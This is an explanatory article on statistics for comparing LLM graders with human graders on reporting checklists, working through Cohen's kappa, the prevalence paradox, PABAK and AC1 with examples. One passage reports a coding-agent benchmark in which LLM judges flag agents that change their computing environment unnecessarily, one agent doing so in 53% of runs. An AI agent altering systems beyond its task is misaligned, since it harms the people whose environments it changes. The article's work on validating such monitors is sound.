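# Measuring agreement between LLM and human graders on checklists where most items are satisfied

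## Checklist grading and the table of paired verdicts

A reporting checklist is a list of the information that a given kind of document should contain. Auditors score a document by recording, for each item, whether the document supplies the information. The practice comes mostly from medicine. The EQUATOR Network promotes fuller reporting of health research, and its *What is a reporting guideline?* describes such a list as the minimum a paper needs for readers to understand it, other researchers to replicate it and doctors to act on it. The STREAM standard applies the same idea to AI developers' reports on model evaluations.

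Large language models (LLMs) do a growing share of this scoring. An *LLM grader* is an LLM prompted to give verdicts on a document, and a *verdict* is one grader's decision on one checklist item for one document: satisfied, not satisfied, or not applicable. Researchers usually judge an LLM grader by how often its verdicts match a human's. When most items on a checklist are satisfied, this agreement rate can be very high even for a grader that makes little use of the document's content.

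### How an audit works

STROBE is the best-known checklist for observational studies, in which researchers follow or survey people without assigning them a treatment. In *The Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE) Statement*, von Elm, Altman and colleagues (2007) presented its 22 items as guidance on what to report and insisted that the checklist should not be used to rate the quality of the research. A badly designed study can satisfy every item if its authors describe the design in full.

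Item 3 requires authors to state their specific objectives, including any hypotheses they fixed in advance. *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)* (Vandenbroucke, von Elm and colleagues, 2007), the companion guide to the checklist, illustrates it with a passage that opens "Our primary objectives were to" and then numbers the objectives. The item is easy to grade because a grader can find a sentence like that in seconds.

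Item 12(d) is much harder to grade. For a cohort study, which follows a group of people over time, authors must describe how they handled loss to follow-up, because the results will mislead if sicker participants drop out more often. The guide's model answer comes from a study of HIV treatment programmes. The study compared the immune-cell counts of patients who had dropped out with those of patients who had stayed, found considerably lower counts among the drop-outs in programmes that made no active effort to trace them, and excluded those programmes from later analyses. A grader has to recognise that comparison and exclusion as an answer to the item. Vandenbroucke and colleagues advise authors to report both the number lost and how the analysis treated them, so when a paper gives only the number, the grader must decide whether half an answer is enough. Sometimes the answer is present but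 not stated, and *Agreement Between Large Language Models, Human Reviewers, and Authors* (Bilgin, Öztürk and colleagues, 2026) points out that an experienced reader can often infer it from a data table or a flowchart. The grader must first identify the study design correctly, because item 12(d) concerns matching in a case-control study and sampling in a cross-sectional survey.

Past audits show that studies satisfy the two items at very different rates. *Evaluation of the reporting quality of observational studies* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) scored 165 public health dissertations in China. All 165 stated their objectives, and 36 (21.8%) satisfied item 12(d), a figure that pools the three versions of the item. For loss to follow-up alone, *Understanding the Variability of Associations*, a review of research on ultra-processed food and depression, found that three of its eight cohort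 studies discussed how they had dealt with it.

The procedure is fairly standard. Cho and Kim (2026), in *An evaluation of STROBE reporting compliance in cross-sectional studies*, audited 192 articles from one Korean nursing journal. Two reviewers first tried the checklist on ten articles and settled decision rules for each item. Each then scored every article independently with yes, no or not applicable, and they discussed their disagreements in two or three rounds until they agreed on one verdict per item. They scored partly reported items as "no" and left "not applicable" out of the denominator. Poorolajal, Cheraghi and colleagues (2011), in *Quality of Cohort Studies Reporting*, also had two people judge each article, but sent disagreements to a third.

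The version of STROBE that Cho and Kim used has 32 entries, counting sub-items separately, so each reviewer gives 6,144 verdicts before any discussion begins.

### Why LLMs do the grading and humans check them

That labour is the main reason for trying LLMs. *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT* (2025), which covers the equivalent checklist for randomised trials, describes manual checking as a significant bottleneck in peer review and in evidence synthesis, the work of combining many studies into one conclusion. Bilgin and colleagues add that human reviewers differ because STROBE lacks strictly objective criteria, which is a second reason to try LLMs. A grader that applied the same threshold to every paper would be useful even if it saved no time.

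The same lack of objective criteria makes an LLM grader hard to test, because there is no answer key. People have to read a paper to judge whether it "adequately" describes how drop-outs were handled, so researchers have competent humans grade the same documents and compare their verdicts with the LLM's.

### Why nearly every document satisfies many of the items

Almost any research paper will satisfy some checklist items, such as including an abstract, some background and a statement of the main results. In Cho and Kim's audit, all 192 articles had all three. By their counts, eight of the 31 applicable sub-items had 100% compliance, twelve had more than 90%, and six had less than 10%. No article described how it handled missing data.

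Journals push the share of satisfied items up further. BMJ tells authors in its *Reporting guidelines* to follow the relevant guideline and upload the completed checklist with their manuscript. Authors fill in the EQUATOR Network's *The STROBE reporting checklist* to demonstrate adherence, and people who must tick a box next to each item tend to write the sentence that lets them tick it. Three years after STROBE appeared, Poorolajal and colleagues looked at 60 cohort studies in six leading medical journals, splitting the checklist into 47 sub-items. Of these, 22 were each satisfied by more than 90% of the studies, and nine were satisfied by all of them.

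The auditor's choice of documents can also raise the share of satisfied items. To compare LLM verdicts with those of each paper's authors, Bilgin and colleagues needed papers that came with a complete checklist. Of the 189 manuscripts they screened, 17 qualified. All 17 came from high-impact journals that mandate STROBE, and the researchers expect reporting in this sample to be better than average.

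The *prevalence* is the share of verdicts that are "satisfied" in the human reference. It varies a good deal between audits. Among applicable verdicts, it was about three quarters in the Poorolajal audit, and Cho and Kim's articles averaged 74% compliance. The example below has a prevalence of 93%. It represents a checklist made up mostly of items like item 3, or documents whose authors used the checklist while writing.

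### The table of paired verdicts

Suppose a human and an LLM grade the same 50 documents on the same 20 items, all of them applicable. This gives 1,000 pairs of verdicts. Each pair has four possible outcomes, so four counts summarize the comparison.

| | LLM: satisfied | LLM: not satisfied | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human: satisfied** | 900 | 30 | 930 |
| **Human: not satisfied** | 50 | 20 | 70 |
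| **Total** | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

Prevalence comes from the human's row total: 930 out of 1,000, or 93%. *Observed agreement*, also known as percent agreement and written p_o, is the share of pairs in which the two verdicts coincide:

p_o = (900 + 20) / 1,000 = 0.92

The 92% agreement overstates how useful the LLM grader is, because 900 of the 920 matches are cases where both graders found something that nearly every document contains. An auditor mostly wants to know about omissions, and the LLM grader flagged only 20 of the 70 that the human found, passing the other 50 as satisfied. It also flagged 30 items that the human had marked as satisfied.

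The totals alone limited p_o to a narrow range. The LLM grader marked 50 items "not satisfied". If the human had considered all 50 satisfied, agreement would have been 88%. If the human had also considered all 50 not satisfied, it would have been 98%. With these totals, a grader whose objections were always right would therefore score only ten percentage points higher than one whose objections were always wrong.

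### Agreement, accuracy and self-consistency

A figure like 92% is observed agreement, and it can also be called accuracy if the human verdicts are assumed to be correct. *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) lays out the same four cells with the human verdict as "ground truth", so the two measures have the same formula and value. Without that assumption, the 30 items that only the human marked satisfied are just disagreements. The LLM grader may have missed a sentence, or the human may have been generous. For this reason, Bilgin and colleagues chose to report agreement instead of accuracy measures.

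The distinction is older than LLMs. Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, a guide for researchers who sort passages of text into categories, separates three properties:

- *Stability*: one coder repeats their own decisions when they code the same documents again.
- *Replicability*: different coders, working independently from the same instructions, reach the same decisions.
- *Accuracy*: the decisions match a standard that people already trust.

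Krippendorff ranks accuracy as the strongest evidence and stability as the weakest. But accuracy requires a trusted standard. Such standards are rare, and where one exists for all the material there is no point in coding it again, so in practice researchers have to rely on replicability. This requires coders to work independently, because those who discuss their decisions or settle doubtful cases by consensus will show deceptively high agreement. An auditor can sensibly compare an LLM grader with verdicts that two humans have reconciled, as Cho and Kim's reviewers did, but measuring how well the humans agreed requires the verdicts they gave before they talked.

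For an LLM grader, stability means self-consistency, or how often the same model gives the same verdict when it grades the same document several times. Measuring it requires no human graders, but a model can be self-consistent and still agree poorly with humans. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had two small open models, with seven and eight billion parameters, score 300 short answers three times each on a scale from 0 to 100. One model gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and the other did so for 92.3%. Their correlations with the average score of nine human raters were 0.275 and 0.340, where 1 would be a perfect linear match. Disagreement among the humans can't explain this, because pairs of raters correlated at 0.967 on average. A stronger model might well track humans better, but its self-consistency wouldn't be evidence of that.

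An LLM grader can also give different verdicts when it grades the same answer again. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), Qwen 3 gave the same judgment on all three runs in only 61.3% of cases on MTBench, a benchmark of open-ended chatbot answers. When a verdict changes between runs, at least one run must disagree with a fixed human verdict, so instability limits how high agreement can be. Bilgin and colleagues ran each model once per article, which mirrors how a human reviewer works but leaves this source of error unmeasured.

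### The always-yes grader

In the same example, a program that marks every item satisfied without opening the document (an *always-yes grader*) would match the human on all 930 items that the human marked satisfied and on none of the other 70. Its observed agreement would be 93%, one percentage point higher than the LLM grader's. It would also be perfectly self-consistent.

The two graders differ only in one column of the table, which holds the 50 items that the LLM grader marked "not satisfied". Changing these verdicts to "satisfied" creates a match with the human in 30 cases and removes one in 20, for a net gain of ten matches. In any such table, the always-yes grader has higher observed agreement whenever the human marks as satisfied more than half of the items that the LLM grader marked "not satisfied". The 50 omissions that the LLM grader overlooked don't affect the comparison, since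 the always-yes grader overlooks them too.

Rao and Callison-Burch describe the reverse case, in which only ten of 100 decisions are positive and a grader that always answers "no" scores 90%. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) recounts a much earlier example. J. P. Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, issued 2,803 experimental tornado forecasts in the spring of 1884, and 96.6% of them proved correct. Two months after Finley published, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that anyone who forecast "no tornado" every time would have been right in 98.2% of cases. Finley had predicted a tornado 100 times and been right 28 times, so changing all 100 of those forecasts to "no tornado" would have raised his score.

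Gilbert's remedy was to estimate how many tornado forecasts would have been correct by luck and subtract them before calculating a score. Hardly anyone since has objected to the principle, but people have disagreed about how much to subtract. Within about six months of Finley's paper, the philosopher C. S. Peirce and the mathematician M. H. Doolittle had each proposed a different measure. For the same set of forecasts, Gilbert's score was 0.216, Peirce's was 0.523 and Doolittle's was 0.142.

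The 92% agreement on the checklist includes some agreement that required no judgement, and how much to subtract for it depends on which imaginary grader is used as the baseline. A grader who flipped a coin for each item would match the human about half the time, while one who always answered yes would match on 93% of items. Cohen's kappa uses a grader who assigns the LLM's own 950 "satisfied" verdicts to items at random, whose expected agreement with the human falls between those two rates.

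## How kappa corrects for chance and why it falls when most items are satisfied

If the LLM grader's verdicts were shuffled at random over the 1,000 items, most would still match the human's, because both graders mark nearly everything satisfied. Kappa subtracts the number of matches expected from shuffling from the number observed, then divides the result by the maximum possible number of matches beyond those expected.

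### Kappa on the 1,000 verdicts

Jacob Cohen published kappa in 1960, and it has dominated the field since. Xie reports in *Agree or Disagree?* that more than 3,300 articles cited Cohen's paper between 1994 and 2009, over ten times the number that cited Scott's pi, the next most cited.

The calculation needs only the row and column totals. The human marked 93% of the items satisfied, so each of the 950 shuffled "satisfied" verdicts has a 93% chance of landing on an item where it matches. That makes 883.5 matches on average. Each of the 50 "not satisfied" verdicts has a 7% chance of matching, which adds another 3.5. The total, as a share of all pairs, is the chance agreement:

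p_e = 0.93 × 0.95 + 0.07 × 0.05 = 0.887

The LLM grader matched the human on 920 items, 33 more than the shuffle would. A perfect grader would have matched on all 1,000, or 113 more than the shuffle. Kappa is the ratio of the two:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887) = 0.033 / 0.113 = 0.29

The same table therefore gives 92% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.29. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and a negative value means less than chance.

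The always-yes grader has a kappa of exactly 0. Its verdicts are all identical, so shuffling them changes nothing, and its chance agreement equals its observed agreement of 93%. Kappa correctly ranks it below the LLM, by 0.29, although its percent agreement is one point higher.

The 33 extra matches split evenly between the two verdicts. The LLM grader and the human agreed on 20 omissions, where the shuffle would give 3.5, and on 900 satisfied items, where it would give 883.5, a surplus of 16.5 in each case. When each grader's totals are fixed, the two surpluses are always equal, because each additional omission that both graders catch also means one more item that both mark satisfied. Kappa therefore depends entirely on how many of the rare omissions both graders find.

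Small changes in observed agreement also change kappa a lot. With these totals, observed agreement could only lie between 88% and 98%, and kappa rises from −0.06 to 0.82 over that range. Kappa can't reach 1 while the two graders' totals differ.

### Scott's pi, Fleiss' kappa, Krippendorff's alpha and phi

Studies of LLM graders often report one or more coefficients other than kappa. Most of the common ones are closely related to kappa and rarely add information when verdicts are binary.

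Scott's pi, from 1955, has the same form as kappa but assumes that both graders mark items "satisfied" at the same rate. Here that rate is the average of 93% and 95%, so p_e = 0.94² + 0.06² = 0.8872, and pi is 0.291, compared with 0.292 for kappa. Averaging the two rates always raises chance agreement by half the squared difference between them, here 0.0002, so the choice between pi and kappa matters only when one grader is far more lenient than the other.

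Xie relays Krippendorff's objection that graders in a reliability study should be interchangeable, so chance agreement should depend on how common each verdict is in the material, not on the two graders' individual habits. This argument is persuasive for two human auditors, but less so for an LLM grader being tested against a human reference, because their roles differ from the start and the LLM's leniency is one of the things under study.

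Fleiss' kappa handles three or more graders. It averages the share of agreeing pairs over all items and computes chance agreement from the pooled rates, which makes it, despite the name, an extension of Scott's pi. Krippendorff's alpha works from disagreements, as 1 minus observed over expected disagreement, and also covers ordered and numerical scales. For two-way verdicts, Rao and Callison-Burch show that the two differ only by a small-sample correction. With N items and R graders,

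α = κ_F + (1 − κ_F) / (N × R)

where κ_F is Fleiss' kappa. In the example the correction adds 0.0004.

Phi is the ordinary correlation coefficient between two columns of ones and zeros, and here it is 0.297. Kappa and phi have the same numerator, the product of the two agreeing cells minus the product of the two disagreeing cells, which is 900 × 20 − 30 × 50 = 16,500. Their denominators are different means of the same two products, 930 × 50 = 46,500 and 950 × 70 = 66,500. Kappa uses the arithmetic mean (56,500) and phi uses the geometric mean (about 55,600). Because an arithmetic mean is never smaller than the geometric mean of the same numbers, kappa is never larger than phi in absolute value, and the two are equal only when both graders mark "satisfied" equally often.

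On two-way verdicts, the Pearson, Spearman and Kendall tau-b correlations and the Matthews coefficient all equal phi. Rao and Callison-Burch therefore warn that a validation study listing all of them reports the same number several times, and that the agreement among them is not additional evidence.

### The two paradoxes of 1990

Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described two counterintuitive properties of kappa, which Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014) restate in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*. First, kappa can be low even though agreement is high, when one verdict is much more common than the other. Second, at the same level of agreement, kappa can be higher when the graders' totals differ than when they match.

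Gwet (2002), in *Inter-Rater Reliability*, illustrates both the correction for chance and the fall in kappa with small tables. Two raters classify 100 subjects and agree on 80. If each calls 50 subjects positive, chance agreement is 0.50 and kappa is 0.60. If each calls 80 positive, chance agreement rises to 0.68 and kappa drops to 0.375, although the raters still disagree on 20 subjects. *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ* gives a similar example, in which two rheumatologists judge whether joint damage has progressed on 46 radiographs. They agree on 38 radiographs in both scenarios, but kappa is lower when they see progression on 80% of the radiographs than when they see it on 37%.

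Gwet illustrates the effect of unequal totals with two raters who agree on 60 out of 100 subjects. Kappa is 0.13 when one rater finds 60 positives and the other finds 70, but it doubles to 0.26 when the second rater finds only 30. Most people would expect the larger difference in totals to lower kappa. *A formal proof of a paradox associated with Cohen's kappa* (2010) proves that this increase happens in general when observed agreement stays fixed.

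This is consistent with the comparison to phi, where a mismatch in totals *lowers* kappa, because the two claims hold different things constant. Between Gwet's two tables, phi rises from 0.13 to 0.31, more steeply than kappa does. The second pair of raters shows a stronger association because their totals were so far apart that they had to disagree on at least 30 subjects, and they disagreed on only 40. Kappa is lower than phi for this pair, but still higher than kappa for the first pair.

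Byrt, Bishop and Carlin proposed in 1993 that anyone who reports kappa should add two indices which separate these effects. The *prevalence index* is the difference between the two agreeing cells as a share of all pairs, and the *bias index* is the same for the two disagreeing cells:

PI = (900 − 20) / 1,000 = 0.88

BI = (50 − 30) / 1,000 = 0.02

The signs don't matter below, because both indices enter as squares. The prevalence index is a different quantity from prevalence itself (93% here): it is zero when the graders agree on as many omissions as satisfied items, and it approaches 1 as agreement piles up in one cell. Xie gives the formula that ties the indices to kappa:

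κ = (2p_o − 1 − PI² + BI²) / (1 − PI² + BI²)

With p_o = 0.92, this is (0.84 − 0.7744 + 0.0004) / (1 − 0.7744 + 0.0004) = 0.066 / 0.226 = 0.29, as before.

The formula shows that on a checklist where most items are satisfied, the prevalence paradox matters far more to an auditor than the paradox of unequal totals. If all 80 disagreements were omissions that the LLM grader overlooked, the bias index would rise from 0.02 to 0.08, but kappa would rise only from 0.29 to 0.31. If the bias index stayed at 0.02 and the prevalence index were zero, kappa would be 0.84.

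### One grader at five prevalences

In those examples, the cell counts change while agreement stays the same, so a reader might suspect that the graders changed too. To rule that out, we can keep the grader fixed and vary the documents. Suppose a grader has a *sensitivity* of 0.95, meaning that it marks 95% of truly satisfied items as satisfied, and a *specificity* of 0.95, meaning that it marks 95% of unsatisfied items as unsatisfied. It agrees with a faultless reference on 95% of items, whatever the prevalence of satisfied items.

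At 95% prevalence, the grader marks 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5% of items satisfied. Chance agreement is then 0.95 × 0.905 + 0.05 × 0.095 = 0.8645, and kappa is (0.95 − 0.8645) / (1 − 0.8645) = 0.63. The table repeats this calculation for other prevalences. In the last column, the faultless reference is replaced with a human who makes errors at the same rates as the grader, but independently of it.

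| Prevalence | Chance agreement | Kappa, faultless reference | Share of the grader's "not satisfied" verdicts that are right | Kappa, human with the same error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.90 | 95% | 0.81 |
| 75% | 0.61 | 0.87 | 86% | 0.76 |
| 90% | 0.79 | 0.76 | 68% | 0.61 |
| 95% | 0.86 | 0.63 | 50% | 0.45 |
| 99% | 0.93 | 0.26 | 16% | 0.14 |

Kappa hardly changes as the share of satisfied items rises from 50% to 75%. It loses more than half its value as the share rises from 95% to 99%, even though the grader is just as good.

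The last column is closer to what a validation study measures, because human reference verdicts contain mistakes too. When omissions are rare, a few wrongly recorded ones in the reference can outnumber the real ones. Gwet calculated kappa for two raters who each have a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9. They agree on 82% of cases at every prevalence, but kappa falls from 0.64 at 50% prevalence to 0.39 at 90%, 0.25 at 95% and 0.07 at 99%.

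So a kappa of 0.45 on a checklist with 95% prevalence is compatible with a grader and a human who each get 19 verdicts in 20 right, but on a balanced checklist it would mean much worse grading. Comparing kappas between two checklists is close to meaningless without the prevalence of each.

### Agreement of 97% with a kappa below zero

*A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (Tan, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether LLMs follow clinical guidelines when they talk to patients. The test conversations were synthetic, so the researchers asked clinicians to check them and had a second group score 300 of them again. One question, scored 0, 0.5 or 1, was whether each conversation contained the recommendation it was meant to contain. The two groups gave identical scores 97.05% of the time, but kappa was −0.01.

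Tan and colleagues attribute this to skewed scores, as over 90% of the conversations got a 1. About nine conversations in 300 got different scores from the two groups, and at that level of agreement kappa can fall below zero only if no conversation was marked down by both. Suppose one group marked down six conversations and the other marked down three different ones. Agreement is 97% and kappa is −0.01. If one of the three had been among the six, kappa would have been 0.21. Because a single conversation can change kappa this much, its value here shows very little about the clinicians, except that the two groups never marked down the same conversation.

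In the study, the groups gave the same score 86.6% of the time on whether the opening of the conversation was a reasonable setting for the recommendation, but kappa was only 0.29. On whether anything in the conversation was clinically odd, kappa was 0.72. Scores on that question were well spread, with 44.3% of conversations getting a 1 and about 55.5% getting 0.5. If the second group's scores had a similar spread, a kappa of 0.72 corresponds to raw agreement of around 86%, almost the same as for the setting.

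The same thing happened with the study's LLM judge, GPT-4o, which checked whether a model had recognised the recommendation in a conversation and whether it had named the right guideline. Based on the shares that Tan and colleagues publish, GPT-4o agreed with humans on roughly 95% of clear-cut cases in both tasks. But kappa was 0.84 for recognition, where about four in five clear-cut answers were right, and 0.62 for naming the guideline, where at least nine in ten were wrong. Both kappa values exclude answers that humans scored 0.5, which made up 41% of the recognition sample.

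#### One violation in 200 runs

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for coding agents, used LLM judges to read agents' logs and flag misbehaviour, such as changing the computing environment unnecessarily. To validate the judges, three people labelled 200 runs, and the majority label served as the reference. On environment changes, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with the humans on 98% of runs, Gemini-3-Flash on 92.5% and DeepSeek-V3.2 on 74%, but all three had a kappa of −0.01.

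If each judge scored all 200 runs, the counts can be worked out from those figures. Claude disagreed with the humans on four runs, and with so few disagreements, kappa can be negative only if Claude and the humans never flagged the same run. All three kappas can then be reproduced only if the humans flagged exactly one run. All three judges missed that violation. Claude flagged three other runs, Gemini 14 and DeepSeek 51, all of which the humans judged clean.

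Do and colleagues attribute their near-zero kappas largely to the prevalence paradox, and for this category they are right, because a single violation isn't enough to show whether a judge recognises violations. But Gemini-3-Flash became the benchmark's main judge, and the headline results include environment violations in 53% of one agent's runs on system tasks. The validation sample contains 14 apparent false alarms by Gemini and no confirmed case of it catching such a violation. Neither fact is visible in the 92.5% agreement rate, which is lower than the 99.5% a judge would have scored by never flagging anything.

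The paradox doesn't explain every low kappa in the study. The judges also checked whether an agent had read exactly the files it needed. Against the same human labels, Gemini reached 96.5% agreement with a kappa of 0.85, DeepSeek 85% with a kappa of −0.01, and Claude 85% with a kappa of 0.08. Gemini's figures imply that roughly 86% of runs had the more common label, so a judge that always gave that label would have agreed with the human labels about as often as DeepSeek and Claude did. The labels still varied enough for a competent judge to get a high kappa, as Gemini did.

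### Is the fall a defect?

Kappa's defenders deny that there is a paradox. Xie, who disagrees with them, describes two versions of their argument. Kraemer, Periyakoil and Noda argued in 2004 that a kappa of zero means either that the raters can't detect the differences among the patients or that the patients hardly differ. On this view, kappa measures how well graders tell cases apart *in a given population*, and a population with almost no variation gives them almost nothing to tell apart. Similarly, if a thermometer is tested only in rooms at 20 degrees, no statistic computed from its readings can show whether it is accurate or stuck.

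In 2005, Werner Vach distinguished two influences on kappa. The first is how often the graders actually gave each verdict. Vach considers this dependence the purpose of the correction, since 92% agreement means something different when both graders say "satisfied" nearly every time. The second is the true prevalence, whose influence he argued is negligible. The table of five prevalences supports that claim in the middle of the range but contradicts it for checklists with a prevalence of 95% or more.

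Xie replies to Kraemer and colleagues that when two qualified professionals agree on 70, 80 or 90% of cases, we should expect *some* reliability, so a coefficient of zero can't be right. That is reasonable for two experienced physicians, but it depends on knowing that the raters are qualified, which the table doesn't show. Whether an LLM grader is qualified is the open question, and the always-yes grader reaches 93% agreement without being qualified.

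The better argument for the defence, to my knowledge of the arithmetic above, is in the fourth column of the table of prevalences.

When 50% of items are satisfied, 95% of the grader's "not satisfied" verdicts are right. If the grader's error rates stay the same, only half of those verdicts are right when 95% of items are satisfied, and one in six when 99% are. Kappa falls as the verdicts become much less useful to an auditor who acts on them.

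A low kappa on a checklist where most items are satisfied can therefore mean either that the grader is weak or that the sample has too few omissions to tell. The number of omissions helps to distinguish the two. In the running example, the LLM grader caught 20 of 70 omissions, which is real evidence that it is weak. One violation in 200 runs, or nine disputed conversations in 300, gives no evidence either way about how well anyone catches the rare case.

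Critics of kappa have mostly changed its chance term, as Gwet did with AC1. In *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, Vach and Gerke object that the two coefficients compare observed agreement with conceptually different things, so replacing one with the other changes what is measured.

### How much of a 33-to-41-point gap is chance?

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports the largest comparison of raw agreement and kappa for LLM judges, with about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges on three benchmarks. On MT-Bench, where a judge sees two chatbot answers and picks A, B or a tie, every judge's rate of exact match with the human label was 33 to 41 percentage points higher than its kappa. Norman and colleagues call this gap "kappa deflation" and attribute it to chance agreement.

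The formula for kappa gives the size of the gap directly:

p_o − κ = (1 − p_o) × p_e / (1 − p_e)

Norman and colleagues put chance agreement on MT-Bench at about one third, which is what three balanced labels would give. The gap between exact match and kappa should then be half the disagreement rate. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, which has an exact match of 84.9%, the gap should be 7.5 points and kappa should be 0.77. But they report a gap of 33.8 points and a kappa of 0.511.

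Ties can account for the difference. Their definition of exact match excludes every comparison that the humans called a tie. They don't say whether kappa does the same, but a chance agreement of one third presupposes three labels, so kappa must include ties. A kappa of 0.511 then requires an observed agreement of about 67%. Including ties would therefore lower Gemini's agreement from 85% to 67%, some 17 points, and the correction for chance would account for only the remaining 16 or so. The split shifts by a few points if judges declare ties less often than humans do, since that raises chance agreement. Either way, about half the gap arises because the two figures have different denominators.

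Norman and colleagues state that Krippendorff's alpha and kappa coincide for two raters, but on MT-Bench their alpha is lower than kappa for all 21 judges, by 0.005 to 0.020. Alpha pools the two graders' label rates, so with thousands of items such a difference appears only when the judge and human use the labels at different rates. Judges that seldom declare a tie would produce this difference. On RewardBench, where each pair has one preferred answer and therefore no human ties, alpha and kappa match to three decimals.

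Balanced label distributions lower chance agreement rather than raising it, as they write, so their explanation of why the gap between raw agreement and kappa varies between benchmarks is backwards. For two graders with the same label rates, chance agreement is the sum of the squared rates, which is smallest when the labels are balanced. It is 0.50 for two equally common labels, 0.82 for a 90–10 split, and one third for three equally common labels. They describe RewardBench as imbalanced, but it was balanced in their experiment because they randomised which answer came first. Its average gap is the smallest of the three, about 10 points, and individual judges' gaps are close to what the kappa formula predicts when chance agreement is one half. Kimi K2.5 matched the humans on 93.7% of pairs, which gives a predicted gap of 6.3 points, and the actual gap was 6.4.

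Their advice to report a chance-corrected figure beside exact match still holds, but subtracting 33 to 41 points from exact match is not a reliable way to estimate kappa on other tasks. An exact match of about 85% corresponded to a kappa of 0.48 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on MT-Bench, 0.69 for GPT-oss 120B on JudgeBench (a set of problems with objectively correct answers) and 0.68 for Mixtral 8x22B on RewardBench. On the 1,000 checklist verdicts, which contain no ties, the gap between exact match and kappa is 63 points.

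Norman and colleagues report the most instructive result for checklists in their appendix. RewardBench's standard set-up always shows the preferred answer in position A, so the human label is "A" for every pair and each judge's kappa is exactly zero, however often it picks the better answer. When they shuffled the positions, the same 21 judges had kappas between 0.62 and 0.90, although the comparisons were no easier.

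Shuffling positions works on RewardBench because a judge can't know where the better answer will appear, so one that always picks A drops to 50% agreement. Suppose an auditor instead swaps the names of the two verdicts on a random half of the checklist items after grading. An always-yes grader would still agree with the human on 93% of items, but chance agreement would fall to one half, so its kappa would rise from 0 to 0.86. The LLM grader's kappa would rise from 0.29 to 0.84, which is the value of PABAK.

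## AC1, PABAK and other coefficients designed for lopsided verdicts

PABAK and AC1 have the same form as kappa and differ from it only in their baseline for chance agreement. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026), a paper on annotation reliability, warns that the word "chance" can hide what this baseline is. It is derived from a model of how graders would give verdicts if they weren't judging the material, rather than observed. In kappa's model, each grader's verdicts are shuffled at random, while PABAK and AC1 use coin flips. On the 1,000 checklist verdicts, this change raises the coefficient from 0.29 for kappa to 0.84 for PABAK and 0.91 for AC1.

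### PABAK: a coin for every item

Suppose a grader who isn't judging an item picks one of the two verdicts with equal probability. This grader matches any other grader half the time, however lopsided the other's verdicts are, so p_e = 0.5 and

PABAK = (p_o − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 2p_o − 1 = 0.84

Researchers have arrived at this coefficient several times. Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein published it as S in 1954, and Xie (2013) uses S as the reference point for comparing kappa with AC1. Holley and Guilford called it the G-index in 1964. The version for q possible verdicts, where the baseline is 1/q, is named after Brennan and Prediger. Byrt, Bishop and Carlin derived it in 1993 by setting the prevalence and bias indices to zero in the formula for kappa, which is why it is called prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa.

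PABAK, under any of its names, adds no information to percent agreement. *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (2026) recommends it as a complement to kappa because it depends only on observed agreement. But that also means 92% agreement becomes a PABAK of 0.84 whether the graders agreed on 20 omissions or on none, and PABAK always ranks graders in the same order as percent agreement does.

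### AC1: a coin for the hard items

Kilem Gwet's objection to the older coefficients is that they treat every verdict as a possible guess, though competent graders don't guess when the answer is obvious. Gwet, in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (2008), starts from two premises. Agreement by chance requires at least one grader to be guessing, and graders guess on only an unknown portion of the items. The baseline is then a product:

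p_e = P(verdicts match, given a guess) × P(at least one grader guesses)

The first factor is 1/2, because a coin toss matches any verdict half the time. Nobody can observe the second factor, so Gwet approximates it from how evenly the verdicts are spread. If p is the graders' mean rate of "satisfied", a verdict has variance p(1 − p). Pure coin-tossing would produce the largest possible variance, 1/4. Gwet takes the ratio of the two, 4p(1 − p), as the estimated share of guessing. Hence

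p_e = 1/2 × 4p(1 − p) = 2p(1 − p)

In the running example p is 0.94. The estimated share of guessing is 22.6%, the chance term is 0.113, and AC1 = (0.92 − 0.113) / (1 − 0.113) = 0.91. The chance term depends, through p, on how often the graders use each label. The screening paper above mistakenly states that it does not.

The variance ratio is based on the idea that guessing by coin toss pulls verdicts towards an even split. If nearly every document satisfies an item, graders who split 50–50 must have guessed often, while those who mark 94% satisfied must have guessed rarely. This works for graders who guess by coin toss, but the ratio measures the spread of the verdicts, not the difficulty of the items.

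Xie, Gadepalli and Cheetham make this criticism in *A Study of Chance-Corrected Agreement Coefficients for the Measurement of Multi-Rater Consistency*, using two sets of 20 cases. Two raters agree on 18 cases in each set. One set is split evenly between two categories. The high agreement suggests that its cases were easy, yet Gwet's estimate of guessing is at its maximum and AC1 is 0.80. In the other set, one rater put all 20 cases in the same category and the other put 18 there. AC1 is higher for this set, at 0.89, even though one rater never used the second category.

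### Converting one coefficient into another

Fleiss' kappa has the chance term P = p² + (1 − p)², the probability that two verdicts drawn from the pooled verdicts match. AC1's term, 2p(1 − p), is the probability that they differ. The two add up to 1. In the example P is 0.887, and 1 − 0.887 = 0.113. This is the difference behind Vach and Gerke's objection: AC1 compares observed agreement with an expected disagreement. For q possible verdicts, Gwet's general formula gives

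p_e(AC1) = (1 − P) / (q − 1)

Papers seldom print P, but it follows from percent agreement and Fleiss' kappa, since 1 − P = (1 − p_o) / (1 − κ_F). With two verdicts the algebra becomes compact:

1 / (1 − AC1) + 1 / (1 − κ_F) = 1 / (1 − p_o)

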